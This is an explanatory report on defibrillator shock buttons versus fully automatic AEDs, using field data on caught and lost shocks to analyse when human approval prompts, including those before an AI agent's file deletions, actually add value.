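# Human Authorisation Before a Machine Acts: Defibrillator Shock Buttons and Approval Steps for AI Systems

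## How a defibrillator and an AI agent each come to act

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device that reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and determines whether the heart needs an electric shock. Airports, schools and offices keep AEDs on the wall for bystanders to use when someone collapses. If a shock is needed, some AEDs wait for a person to press a button, while others warn people to stand clear and then give the shock automatically.

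People who build AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Many agents ask the user for permission before at least some of these actions. An authorisation step is any point at which a machine's proposed action waits until a person permits it. Its value depends on how many wrong actions it stops, how many right actions it prevents and how much time it takes. Defibrillators are a good place to start measuring these effects because they perform a single kind of action, manufacturers sell them with and without the step, and they record the heart's rhythm, so doctors can check afterwards whether a shock was right.

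### Cardiac arrest and the cost of a minute

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve automated external defibrillators (AEDs) before companies can market them in the United States. The FDA's web page *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* defines sudden cardiac arrest as the heart suddenly and unexpectedly ceasing to beat. The person collapses and stops responding. Breathing stops or turns into slow, irregular gasps that bystanders often mistake for real breathing. The American Heart Association's *Part 7*, the basic life support chapter of its 2025 resuscitation guidelines, says a lay rescuer should assume cardiac arrest whenever an adult is unresponsive and is either not breathing or only gasping. Lay rescuers do not check for a pulse, because even professionals struggle to feel one reliably. About 10% of the people whom US ambulance services treat for cardiac arrest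 outside hospital survive to go home, according to *Part 9*, the chapter on advanced care in the same guidelines.

Ventricular fibrillation is one of the heart rhythms that can cause cardiac arrest. The electrical signals in the heart's lower chambers become disordered, so the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. A strong shock across the chest can stop the disorder and give the heart's normal rhythm a chance to return. Ventricular fibrillation and pulseless ventricular tachycardia, a very fast rhythm without a pulse, are called shockable rhythms because a shock can end them. A shock does not help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole, or "flat line"). Roughly 10% to 40% of people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital have a shockable rhythm when someone first records it. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is chest compressions with or without rescue breaths, keeps some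 blood moving during the arrest but seldom restores a working rhythm.

Delay harms both the brain and the heart. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review by Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026), reports that cells begin to suffer within 60 to 90 seconds and that irreversible brain injury speeds up after about four minutes without CPR. Fibrillation also uses up the heart muscle's energy reserves, which makes a shock less likely to work, and it tends to decay into asystole, which no shock can treat.

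Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, used a Dutch registry to study 3,723 patients whose collapse was witnessed and whose first recorded rhythm was ventricular fibrillation. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% when it came after more than sixteen minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% relative drop in the probability of leaving hospital alive, so a 50% chance would fall to 47%. The study is observational, and although the researchers adjusted for age, sex, CPR and location, fast and slow rescues may differ in other ways. An older review, *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004), gives a steeper estimate of 7% to 10% per minute.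 On either estimate, waiting a few seconds for someone to press a button does a patient little harm, provided someone does press it.

### From pads to shock

When a user turns on the Defibtech DDU-100, a semi-automatic defibrillator, a recorded voice tells them to call for help, bare the patient's chest, and peel and attach the pads. For an adult, one pad goes just below the right collarbone and the other over the ribs on the left side. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal and later carry the shock. The device first checks that the pads have good contact with the skin. The voice then tells everyone to stop CPR and not touch the patient, because movement spoils the signal.

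An algorithm now classifies the rhythm as shockable or non-shockable. If it is non-shockable, the device does not charge, and the voice prompts the user to begin CPR. If it is shockable, the device issues shock advice, which is its decision that the patient should get a shock, and starts charging. The voice warns people to stand clear. The device keeps analysing the rhythm while it charges, before any person has the chance to check its decision. It cancels if the rhythm changes to one that a shock would not help, a pad comes loose, or the patient moves too much.

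Once the device has charged, the shock button flashes and a voice prompt tells the user to press it. Pressing it delivers the shock. If nobody presses it within 30 seconds, the device cancels the shock and moves straight to CPR. After a shock, a compulsory period of CPR follows, and then the analysis starts again.

At all other times, pressing the button does nothing. The user can withhold a shock that the AED has advised, but cannot give one without that advice, even when convinced that the patient needs it.

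### Where the two versions part

The FDA distinguishes the two types of AED by what happens after the analysis. A semi-automated AED prompts the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automated AED's software delivers it without user intervention. The first A in AED stands for "automated" and covers both types, but some medical writers reserve "automatic" for devices that need no press. In this report, "semi-automatic" means that the AED gives the shock only after a press, and "fully automatic" means that it warns people to stand clear and then gives the shock itself.

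The DDU-120 is the fully automatic version of the DDU-100. Defibtech (2021) covers both in a single eight-step operating guide, and the instructions differ only at step six, which delivers the shock. The DDU-100 prompts the user to press the shock button, while the DDU-120 counts "3, 2, 1" aloud and delivers the shock itself. According to the DDU-120's manual (Defibtech, 2017), the user can still prevent the shock, but only by holding down the power button for about two seconds to switch the device off.

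Both models use the same rhythm-analysis algorithm to determine whether to advise a shock. Defibtech uses it in all its AEDs, according to Innolitics' *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100, Lifeline/ReviveR AUTO DDU-120*, a copy of the FDA's 2018 safety summary for the devices. Given the same heart signal, the two should therefore give the same advice, and any difference in what happens to the patient must come from how the shock is released. Comparing AEDs from two different makers would not isolate the button's effect as well.

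Whether someone must press the button can be a setting on a single machine. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe a hospital defibrillator, the Powerheart, that stays connected to patients at risk and runs in either an "advisory" mode, in which staff deliver the shock, or an "automatic" mode. Doctors can program a delay of 10 seconds to 10 minutes before each shock. In one recording, doctors had set a one-minute delay, but the patient's dangerous rhythm ended by itself after 24 seconds and the device cancelled the shock. A pause can therefore prevent some unnecessary actions without a human decision, if the machine keeps checking during it.

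### One action by an AI agent

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to free up space on a company server. The agent's core is a language model, a program that produces text and cannot delete anything by itself. Ordinary software around the model sends it the request and a list of the tools it may use, and the model returns a plan to find the largest folders, work out which ones nobody uses, and delete those.

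The first few steps only read information, and the software may run them immediately. Then the model proposes a command that deletes a folder of old backups. At this stage the command is only text. The surrounding software checks it against the agent's settings, finds that deletions need approval, and shows the engineer a permission prompt, which is a message asking the user to approve one action. If the engineer approves, the software runs the command and sends the result to the model, which chooses its next step. If the engineer refuses, the software sends the refusal to the model, which may propose something else.

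An agent's actions follow nearly the same order as the AED's. The proposed command corresponds to the shock advice, the permission prompt to the flashing button, and execution to the shock. But a rescuer authorises one kind of action, perhaps a few times in an emergency, whereas an agent may propose dozens of different commands in an afternoon, each of which takes some reading to understand. The DDU-100 also keeps checking the rhythm while it charges, and cancels the shock if nobody presses the button within 30 seconds. A permission prompt can often sit unanswered for hours, and by the time the engineer approves the deletion, a colleague may have started using the folder.

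### Permit, veto, or no human decision

A designer can give the person at the end of either sequence one of three levels of control. With an authorisation step, the machine waits for the person's approval before acting. With a veto step, it acts unless the person stops it in time. With neither, it acts on its own decision and nobody has a say at that point. If the person doesn't respond because they are distracted, frightened or absent, the machine waits in the first arrangement and acts in the other two.

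| Arrangement | Defibrillator | AI agent | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Semi-automatic AED with a shock button | Permission prompt before a deletion | The action does not happen |
| Veto | Fully automatic AED with a countdown and a power button | Notice that a deletion will start in ten minutes, with a cancel button | The action happens |
| No human decision | Defibrillator implanted in the patient's chest | Agent with standing permission to delete files | The action happens |

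The DDU-120 is hard to classify in this table. It needs no user intervention by the FDA's definition, but the user can veto a shock with the power button. A veto is a human decision in practice only if the user has enough time to react, and the DDU-120 allows little. A rescuer who first has doubts when the countdown starts must find the button and hold it for two seconds before the countdown ends. One who has doubts earlier can also use the charging time.

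Even a fully automatic AED needs someone to judge that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally, fetch the device and attach the pads. Likewise, an agent with standing permission to delete files acts on a request that a person wrote. The three arrangements concern only the last moment before the action.

### The two errors and how to count them

A machine may take the wrong action, such as shocking a heart that does not need it or deleting the only good backup, or the right action may not happen. The FDA's safety summary includes both errors among the probable adverse effects of an AED. Shocking a patient who still has a pulse can cause ventricular fibrillation or cardiac arrest, and failing to deliver a shock during fibrillation may result in death or permanent injury.

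A lost action is a correct action that the machine proposes but that does not happen because the person refuses it or fails to release it. The term excludes correct actions that the machine never proposes, because an authorisation step has no influence on those omissions.

Engineers describe the machine's own errors with two rates. Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010), three FDA scientists, define them for AEDs in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*. Sensitivity is the probability that the device advises a shock when the rhythm really is shockable. Specificity is the probability that it advises no shock when the rhythm really is non-shockable. They illustrate both with an imaginary device:

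| True rhythm | Shock advised | No shock advised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shockable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Non-shockable | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 95 out of 100, or 95%. Specificity is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. A designer can trade one for the other by moving the algorithm's threshold. For example, an AED that advised a shock for everybody would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

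A person at the button decides only the 105 cases in which the device advises a shock, and in 10 of them the advice is wrong. If, for illustration, users hold back in 4 of those 10 cases and also fail to press in 2 of the 95 correct ones, their catch rate, the share of wrong proposed actions that they stop, is 40%, and the authorisation step has caused two lost actions. Six patients still get a shock they did not need. Seven patients with a shockable rhythm get none, five because the device missed them and two because the user did not press the button. Whether the button does more good than harm depends on how much worse a missing shock is than an unneeded one.

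The share of shock advice that is wrong also depends on how many of the patients have a shockable rhythm. Krauthamer and colleagues considered a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, used on adults of whom 23% have a shockable rhythm. Its shock advice would be right 96.4% of the time, so roughly one press in 28 would deliver a wrong shock. Similarly, if only a handful of the several thousand commands an AI agent proposes are dangerous, nearly every permission prompt a user reads will concern a harmless one.

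AEDs do well on recorded rhythms. Defibtech's algorithm detected more than 97% of 227 samples of ventricular fibrillation. It correctly advised no shock for all 213 normal rhythms and 113 flat lines, and for more than 99% of 248 samples of other non-shockable rhythms. These tests are easier than a rescue because, as Krauthamer and colleagues point out, the standard recordings contain no interference from movement or electrical equipment. Still, a person at the shock button would have had no wrong shocks to stop among the 326 normal rhythms and flat lines, and could only have prevented needed shocks among the fibrillation samples.

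## Decide what the person is there to check

Pressing a shock button can do four jobs: confirm that the patient's heart rhythm needs a shock, confirm that nobody is touching the patient, set the moment of the shock, and make one person responsible for it. Each job requires different knowledge, so someone well placed to do one may have nothing to contribute to another. The designer of an authorisation step therefore has to decide which job the step is for before anyone can judge whether it works.

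### What a bystander at the button knows

A bystander sees no heart trace they can read, and a wrong prompt to press the button sounds the same as a right one. In Krauthamer and colleagues' hypothetical example, a bystander who refused one prompt in ten at random would, on average, stop one of the 10 wrong shocks but also nine or ten of the 95 right ones.

Bystanders can see some signs that bear on the diagnosis, such as whether the patient groans, opens their eyes or pushes a hand away. But they already used these signs when they judged the patient unresponsive and attached the pads. When they are about to press the button, looking again helps only if something has changed since then, for example if the patient woke while the device was charging.

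Contact is much easier to check, because anyone standing over the patient can see a hand on the patient's arm. An AED can detect movement through its pads, but a still hand may not show up in the signal. Researchers can use simulated rescues to test whether rescuers actually look before they press the button.

The bystander also knows when the people nearby are ready. St John's *whats the difference between a semi or fully automatic*, a web page from a New Zealand ambulance service, lists two advantages of the button. It gives people time to stand back, and it lets the rescuer deliver the shock as quickly as possible and then restart chest compressions. Both advantages concern contact with the patient and timing. According to the page, both types of AED always make the diagnostic decision themselves.

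A quick restart matters because CPR reduces the harm from each minute's delay to about a third, according to *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Still, the user can choose when to give the shock only once the device is ready. The button lets them wait for a helper to move away, whereas a fixed countdown runs for the same time whether or not the helper has moved.

Responsibility differs from the other reasons for involving a person because someone can take it on without knowing anything. The patent *Semiautomatic defibrillator with heart rate alarm driven by shock advisory algorithm* describes the algorithm as giving advice and leaves the operator to start the shock. Under that wording the person decides whether to shock, whereas under St John's the machine decides, even though the person presses the button in both cases. Feeling responsible may make a rescuer check more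 carefully that nobody is touching the patient, but it cannot help them read a heart trace they can't see.

### How the shock button arrived

The original idea did not include a button. In August 1970 the Cardiac Resuscitator Corporation of Portland, Oregon, applied for a patent on a machine that would diagnose a stopped heart and treat it automatically. Welborn and Holznagel (*Cardiac Resuscitator*, 1973) imagined it in ambulances, factories, offices and hotels, where people with little skill could use it "without the need of an expert diagnosis".

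Its safeguard was a second measurement. One sensor picked up the heart's electrical activity. Another did roughly what a doctor does when feeling for a pulse, by picking up small changes in the body's electrical resistance that occur when the heart moves blood. If the machine detected both, it did nothing. If it detected neither, it gave small pacing pulses to stimulate a heartbeat. If it detected electrical activity but no sign of moving blood, it gave a defibrillating shock. The rule was cruder than a modern algorithm, since it would also have shocked a heart with orderly electrical signals but no pulse, which doctors do not treat with a shock.

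The same company later made the Heart-Aid, which physicians Arch Diack and W. Stanley Welborn and engineer Robert Rullman conceived in the early 1970s. The National EMS Museum in the United States describes it as the first AED designed for a bystander. Marvin Wayne, a physician who used it on several patients, explains how it worked in *The Forgotten History of the Heart-Aid*, published by HMP Global Learning Network. One electrode sat on a tube that the user put into the patient's mouth, and the other was a pad on the upper abdomen. A responsive person would gag on the tube, and the user would stop. If a small microphone detected breathing, the device was blocked. Otherwise, it measured the heart's electrical activity to determine whether a shock was needed.

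The user pressed a button, but only to start this process. Wayne said there was "not a lot of warning, and it fired". The user had authorised the machine to decide, but nobody had authorised the particular shock.

Wayne recalls concerns that the device would shock people who did not need it. "So fully automated was not the way to go," he says, and later devices required someone to press a button. This is one doctor's memory from decades later, and documents from the 1980s only partly support it.

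In 1981 Tacker, a Purdue University researcher who worked on implanted defibrillators, warned that an automatic shock to a beating heart "could kill the patient", according to Purdue University's *Implantable Device Restarts Heart*. His answer was to make the monitoring as close to fail-safe as possible. A button would be of little use on an implanted device, because the device has to act when the patient is unconscious and perhaps alone.

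Physio-Control, another American manufacturer, applied in March 1984 for a patent on a portable defibrillator that did have a shock button. Morgan, Yerkovich and colleagues (1986) designed it for the families of people with known heart disease. In *Interactive portable defibrillator*, they noted that the risk from improper use was one reason defibrillators had stayed in hospitals and emergency services.

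Their device had three buttons, marked YES, NO and SHOCK. After a prompt to give CPR, the screen displayed a question about whether the patient was unconscious. If the operator pressed NO, the device withheld the shock and repeated the question a few seconds later, in case the patient's condition had changed. If the operator pressed YES, the device analysed the heart signal, starting again if it detected movement. When it found that a shock was appropriate, the screen displayed an instruction to press SHOCK.

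The YES button gave the device information it could not get from the electrodes. The purpose of the SHOCK button is less clear. The patent's summary lists the operator's "assent" as an optional feature and gives no reason. The order of events hints that the button may not have been meant as a check that nobody was touching the patient. Pressing it started the charging, and the shock followed automatically once the charge was high enough, so someone could touch the patient after the operator's last chance to check. The DDU-100 suits that check much better because it charges first and then waits for the press.

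Morgan and colleagues also built in a tape recorder. One track stored the heart signal and the other stored voices and the device's status, and a mechanism made a distinctive sound when the device delivered a shock. Medical staff could then reconstruct what had happened. If an organisation mainly wants to know who did what and when, a good record can provide that without making anyone wait.

*Efficacy of an automated external defibrillator* (1986) provides evidence on how often an AED's algorithm would need correcting. It reports a test of a commercial device on 205 heart rhythms that rescuers had recorded during real cardiac arrests. The device had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 100%, so there were no wrong shocks for a person to stop.

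However, the recordings all came from people in cardiac arrest. A rescuer can also cause a needless shock by attaching the device to someone who has only fainted, and this may have been part of the worry about the Heart-Aid. The bystander can help catch that mistake, because the person may stir or start to breathe normally. The history therefore shows a general fear of needless shocks, but not that designers expected an untrained person to catch a misread heart rhythm. They may equally have been thinking of the people standing around the patient.

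### When the press is itself evidence

An untrained person can check the diagnosis very well with one kind of defibrillator, the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator. This is a vest that monitors the heart of a high-risk patient and can give a shock. When its algorithm detects what may be a dangerous rhythm, an alarm goes off. The vest then gives the shock unless the patient presses the response buttons.

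This works because a patient in ventricular fibrillation passes out within seconds, so someone who is pressing a button is not in ventricular fibrillation, whatever the algorithm's result. The patient does not need to read a heart trace or know any medicine, because pressing the button shows that they are conscious.

The arrangement is a veto step, which is the right choice here because patients who need the shock cannot ask for it. An authorisation step would fail when the shock was needed. However, a missing press is weaker evidence than a press, since a patient who doesn't press may instead be asleep or unable to find the buttons.

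The largest body of evidence here comes from VEST, a randomised trial in four countries reported in *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018). The researchers enrolled patients who had just had a heart attack and whose left ventricle pumped out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. These patients have a high risk of sudden death, but doctors usually wait 40 to 90 days before implanting a defibrillator. The researchers randomly assigned 1,524 patients to a defibrillator vest plus standard treatment and 778 to standard treatment alone, and followed them for about 90 days.

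Deaths from dangerous heart rhythms, the trial's main outcome, came to 1.6% in the vest group and 2.4% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Low use may have hidden a benefit. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing the vest at the time. Since the trial compared having a vest with not having one, it did not directly test the response buttons. But the vests recorded how patients used them:

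| Event in the vest group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Received at least one appropriate shock | 20 |
| Received at least one inappropriate shock | 9 |
| Stopped at least one shock by pressing the buttons | 69 |
| Stopped more than five shocks | 15 |

The count of stopped shocks covers only alarms that lasted more than 30 seconds. The vests produced 57,451 alarms during the trial, about one for every 31 hours of wear, and half of them lasted seven seconds or less.

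Olgin and colleagues do not say how many of the stopped shocks were wrong. If we generously assume that all 69 patients stopped a wrong shock, and that none of them was among the nine who received one, then 69 of 78 people, or 88%, prevented a wrong shock. Even then, nine patients received a wrong shock that they could have stopped with a button press, if they were awake.

The buttons may also have delayed some shocks that patients needed. Three of the 69 stopped a shock, received appropriate shocks within a few minutes, and died. It is unclear whether the earlier press contributed, because appropriate shocks ended the dangerous rhythm in every patient who received them. Some people stay awake for a while in ventricular tachycardia, the other shockable rhythm, and collapse later. A press shows only that the patient is conscious at that moment, so the vest has to keep monitoring after a veto,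 as it evidently did in these three cases.

### Whether a trained reader adds anything

Unlike a bystander, a paramedic can read a heart trace, and so might be able to make the diagnosis. Manual defibrillators give some idea of how well this would work, because the paramedic using one reads the trace and decides whether to shock without an algorithm.

In *Comparison of hands-off time during CPR with manual and semi-automatic defibrillation* (2007), paramedics treated a manikin using both modes. Neither the paramedics nor the AED missed any ventricular fibrillation. The AED advised no inappropriate shocks, but 12% of the paramedics' shocks in manual mode were inappropriate. However, compressions stopped for about 20% of the resuscitation in manual mode, compared with 30% in semi-automatic mode. Glick and colleagues (2014), summarising earlier research, also write that manual defibrillation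 avoids the pause for the computer's analysis but is associated with more inappropriate shocks.

A small Danish pilot found a similar gap in accuracy without the pressure of a rescue. Betzer and Lyngby, whose abstract appears in *Meeting abstracts from the first European Emergency Medical Services congress (EMS2016)* (2017), invited 39 ambulance staff to classify heart rhythms in an online questionnaire, and 14 took part. All 14 saw the same 20 rhythms, presented as coming from a five-year-old in cardiac arrest, and judged whether each was shockable. They were right 93% of the time and took 6.4 seconds on average. An AED given the same rhythms was right every time and took 6.7 seconds. With 14 volunteers and 20 rhythms, the exact figures don't mean much, but they give no sign that ambulance staff could improve on the algorithm.

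Both studies compare a person with an algorithm. An authorisation step would put the person after the algorithm, so the result would depend on how often each is wrong. Suppose a device advises a shock 1,000 times and is right in 964 cases, the rate in one of Krauthamer and colleagues' examples, and a paramedic checks every case and misreads 7% of traces, whether or not the device was right. The paramedic would stop about 33 of the 36 wrong shocks but also block about 67 of the 964 right ones, or about two for every wrong shock stopped. A patient in fibrillation who gets no shock will probably die.

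Even this calculation overstates how much the paramedic's check helps, because it assumes that the paramedic and the algorithm make mistakes independently. Both read the same electrical signal, so if movement or a loose pad distorts it enough to mislead the algorithm, it may well mislead the paramedic too.

A trained person can do better by looking at the patient and the surroundings instead of the screen. A paramedic may notice that the patient is breathing, or that a colleague is shaking the stretcher and making the trace resemble fibrillation. Training helps them understand what they see, but the check is useful because they can see things the algorithm had no access to.

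### The independent-information test

These cases lead to a test for any authorisation step. Before adding the step, the designer should be able to name a piece of independent information, meaning something the person knows or can see that the machine did not use in its decision. The person must have that information when they are asked, and it must be able to change their answer. An example such as "whether a hand is on the patient" is specific enough, but "human judgement" is too vague to count.

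| Person and action | Independent information | What the press can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander giving a shock with an AED | Whether anyone is touching the patient, or the patient has woken | Check contact, choose the moment and occasionally correct the diagnosis |
| Patient stopping a shock from a vest | That they are conscious | Correct the diagnosis |
| Paramedic reading the same trace as the algorithm | None, unless they also look at the patient | Add little to the diagnosis |
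| Engineer approving an AI agent's deletion of old backups | That an auditor asked for those backups this morning | Stop a wrong deletion |
| User approving a script they cannot read | None about what the script does | Place responsibility |

The last two rows could describe the same permission prompt shown to two different people, so its value as a check depends on what the recipient knows. Even an engineer who knows about the auditor's request may not connect it with the deletion if the prompt displays only the agent's own summary, such as "delete unused files". An engineer who checks the deletion by rereading the agent's log has, like the paramedic, only the evidence the machine had, and will probably read it less patiently. Opening the folder, or asking a colleague who uses it, would give the engineer new evidence.

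Once designers have identified the information they need, they may find a better way to get it than a request for approval. Morgan and colleagues' device asked the operator directly whether the patient was conscious. An agent could likewise ask "Does anyone still need the backups from before March?", which directs the engineer to the fact that matters. Sometimes the machine can collect the fact itself, as the Heart-Aid did with its microphone. If the agent can look up the auditor's request in the company's records, it doesn't need the engineer to supply that information, and the approval step needs another justification.

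A step that passes the test works only if the person also notices the request, has time to think and is willing to refuse. If a step fails because nobody can name anything that the person would know and the machine would not, pressing the button may still establish who is responsible, but it gives the person no better way to tell a wrong action from a right one. The designer can then find a reviewer who knows something the machine does not, give the existing reviewer a way to find out, or work on making the machine more accurate, as the Purdue researchers did.

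## Count what the shock button catches and what it loses

After a rescue, doctors can download an AED's recording, judge for themselves whether each rhythm was shockable, and compare their answer with what the device advised and what happened next. They can then count the wrong shocks that people prevented and the needed shocks that were never delivered.

The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Use of the automatic external defibrillator in the Netherlands* (2002) called the AED's rhythm diagnosis excellent even in the field, and concluded that "the ease of operation rules out life-threatening mistakes". Dutch rescuers then began to use AEDs far more often, and reports of failing devices also increased. In most cases nobody knew where the failure came from, according to Zijlstra's doctoral thesis, *The contribution of lay rescuers in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2018).

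### What followed 1,091 shock advices

*Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 recordings from AEDs that rescuers used between January 2012 and December 2014. An AED analyses the heart rhythm repeatedly during a rescue, so the recordings contained 3,310 analyses, about three each. The device advised a shock in 1,091 of these analyses, and that advice was wrong 44 times (4%).

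No shock followed 59 of the 1,091 shock advices. In 33 of those cases, the operator (the person using the AED) failed to deliver the shock. Somebody removed the AED in 17 cases, the operator pressed the off button in 8, and the remaining case had some other cause.

The 59 missing shocks include both catches, where the advice to shock was wrong, and lost actions, where it was right. The study's other totals let us separate them. The AEDs advised a shock 1,091 times and were right 1,047 times. They also failed to detect 26 shockable rhythms, so there were 1,073 shockable rhythms in total, and 67 of these got no shock. The 67 include all 26 undetected rhythms, because the button does nothing without shock advice. In the other 41, the device correctly advised a shock but none followed. The advice must therefore have been wrong in the remaining 18 of the 59 cases.

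| Shock advice | Shock given | No shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,006 | 41 | 1,047 |
| Wrong | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Total | 1,032 | 59 | 1,091 |

People stopped 18 of the 44 needless shocks that were advised, a catch rate of 41%. Of the 1,047 shocks that were correctly advised, 41 (3.9%) were not delivered. More than two needed shocks were lost for each needless one stopped, because correct advice was much more common than wrong advice.

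### How people stopped 18 wrong shocks

A 41% catch rate is surprisingly high for people who mostly can't read a heart trace. If the operators had withheld shocks at random at the overall rate of 59 in 1,091, they would have stopped only two or three of the 44 wrong ones. They were about ten times as likely to withhold a wrong shock as a right one, so something must have been different about the situations in which the shock was wrong.

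Perhaps the operators noticed that the patient was breathing or had started to move. But a single event can cause both the wrong advice and the missing shock, without anyone judging the advice to be wrong. Zijlstra and colleagues attribute 28 of the 44 cases of wrong advice to the operator and 15 to the device, with one unexplained. A rescuer who keeps doing chest compressions during the analysis may produce a signal that resembles fibrillation, and may then be too busy with compressions to press the button. Or an ambulance crew may disturb the signal by moving the patient, and then remove the AED to attach their own defibrillator.

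People may have stopped anywhere from 0 to 18 wrong shocks by leaving the button alone. Removals and switch-offs add up to 25 cases, enough to account for all 18, and people can also remove or switch off a fully automatic AED.

A smaller study of professional users found that almost the same proportion of wrong shocks was stopped. In *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators*, Calle and colleagues (2015) reviewed 837 rhythm analyses from 135 patients whom ambulance personnel had treated. Two physicians judged each analysis independently, and a third settled disagreements. The AEDs wrongly classified a rhythm as shockable 25 times. Fifteen of these errors led to a needless shock, and the other ten (40%) did not.

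It is unclear what prevented the ten shocks. The crews may have withheld some, and the AEDs may have cancelled others, since devices such as the DDU-100 keep analysing the rhythm while they charge. For any shocks the AEDs cancelled, the button made no difference, because a fully automatic AED with the same algorithm would have cancelled them too.

Of the AEDs' 150 shock advices in this study, 125 were for shockable rhythms and 25 were wrong. That is one in six, compared with one in 25 in the larger Dutch study, so the person at the button had proportionally more errors to catch. Outside interference, such as movement, explained nine of the errors, and someone at the scene might have noticed its source. In 13 others the algorithm erred without any outside interference, and a crew member who looked only at the patient would have had little reason to doubt the advice.

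*Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a mistake of this kind, involving a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest. The upper chambers of his heart were quivering, but few of their signals reached the lower chambers, which produced only a slow backup beat. The AED correctly advised no shock. About two minutes later, it analysed the rhythm again during a pause in the backup beats, when the signal contained only the small waves from the upper chambers. The AED mistook these waves for ventricular fibrillation, and a shock followed.

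The cause was a design choice about how weak a signal must be before an AED treats it as a flat line. This model's threshold was 0.08 millivolts, whereas other AEDs use 0.1 to 0.2, and the man's waves measured between 0.08 and 0.2. A higher threshold might have prevented the shock. A bystander probably could not have prevented it, because the man was in cardiac arrest throughout and may have looked the same during both analyses.

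### What removing the button would change

Zijlstra and colleagues conclude that fully automatic AEDs "may prevent the majority of these errors". Their own numbers do not support this very well.

They counted 129 errors: 44 wrong shock advices, 26 overlooked shockable rhythms and 59 missing shocks. They attributed 93 of these (72%) to the operator or the circumstances of use: 28 of the wrong shock advices, 6 of the overlooked rhythms and all 59 missing shocks.

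Removing the button would not prevent the first 34 of these 93 errors, because a fully automatic AED can misread the rhythm just as easily if someone moves the patient during the analysis. Removing it would help with the 33 shocks that operators failed to deliver. The 17 removals and 8 switch-offs are harder to judge, since a fully automatic AED would have helped only if it had given the shock before someone intervened.

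Removing the button could therefore address between 33 and 58 of the 129 errors, or 26% to 45%. That would be more than half of the 93 operator-related errors only if the device would also have given most of the shocks that removals and switch-offs prevented.

The total of 129 also includes each of the 18 catches twice, once as wrong advice and once as a missing shock. By that method, a fully automatic AED that shocked those 18 patients would have "prevented" 18 errors. It is better to count what happened to the patients. With the button, 67 shockable rhythms got no shock and 26 non-shockable rhythms got one. If every advised shock had gone ahead, 26 shockable rhythms would have got no shock and 44 non-shockable rhythms would have got one. That is 41 fewer missing shocks and 18 more needless ones.

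Those figures are an upper limit, because they assume that a fully automatic AED would have delivered its shock before every removal and switch-off. If it had added only the 33 shocks that operators failed to deliver, at least 15 of them would have been needed, because only 18 of all the missing shocks followed wrong advice. The other 18 could have been needed, needless or a mix.

Field data from fully automatic AEDs are scarce. Users of one such device, the HeartSine SAM 360P, supplied recordings of 47 uses between August 2015 and April 2019. Six of the patients were not in cardiac arrest, which left 41 for analysis. Of these, 26 had a shockable rhythm, and all received an immediate shock. The device's decision was correct in 233 of 236 rhythm analyses, and it gave one needless shock.

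A semi-automatic AED might well have matched the result of 26 out of 26. If 3.9% of needed shocks were not delivered, as in the Dutch recordings, all 26 patients would still have got their shock about 36% of the time. It would take several hundred patients to show that removing the button made a difference. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since it includes only rescues whose recordings users chose to share. HeartSine has a commercial interest in the subject and sponsored Torney's *Usability engineering methods for assessing the human-machine interface of automated external defibrillators* (2022), a doctoral thesis that Ulster University's research catalogue links to the SAM 360P analysis.

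### The same imbalance in other recordings

Most studies of real rescues don't separate the device's advice from the user's response. They count how many shockable rhythms got a shock and how many non-shockable ones did. These counts measure the person and the machine together, so they can't give a catch rate, but they show which kind of failure is more common.

MacDonald and colleagues (2001), in *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use*, reviewed 3,448 rhythms from cardiac arrests in Boston between 1995 and 1997. They found 132 errors. Two were needless shocks, and in the other 130 a shockable rhythm got no shock. They attributed 55 of these missed shocks to the AED and 70 to the operator, and could not classify five.

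Operators and AEDs together shocked 81% of the shockable rhythms in Boston. Without the 70 operator errors, the figure would have been about 91%. Removing the shock button might not have produced that improvement, because some of the 70 errors may have been of other kinds, such as moving the patient during the analysis or switching the device off.

Public AEDs in and around Paris gave an intermediate result, with about 88% of shockable rhythms getting a shock. Derkenne, Jost and colleagues (2020), in *Insufficient quality of public automated external defibrillator recordings*, recovered 182 recordings from 258 patients treated between 2017 and 2019. The researchers could not analyse about half of the inappropriate decisions because the recordings were too incomplete, so it is unclear how often the user was responsible.

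| Recordings | Shockable rhythms that got no shock | Shocks that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1995–1997 (MacDonald and colleagues) | 19% | 0.4% |
| Netherlands, 2012–2014 (Zijlstra and colleagues) | 6% | 2.5% |
| Paris area, 2017–2019 (Derkenne and colleagues) | 12% | 1.8% |

The table can't be used to rank the cities, because the two columns have different denominators and the devices and users differed. But in all three places, far more patients' rhythms missed a needed shock than received an unnecessary one.

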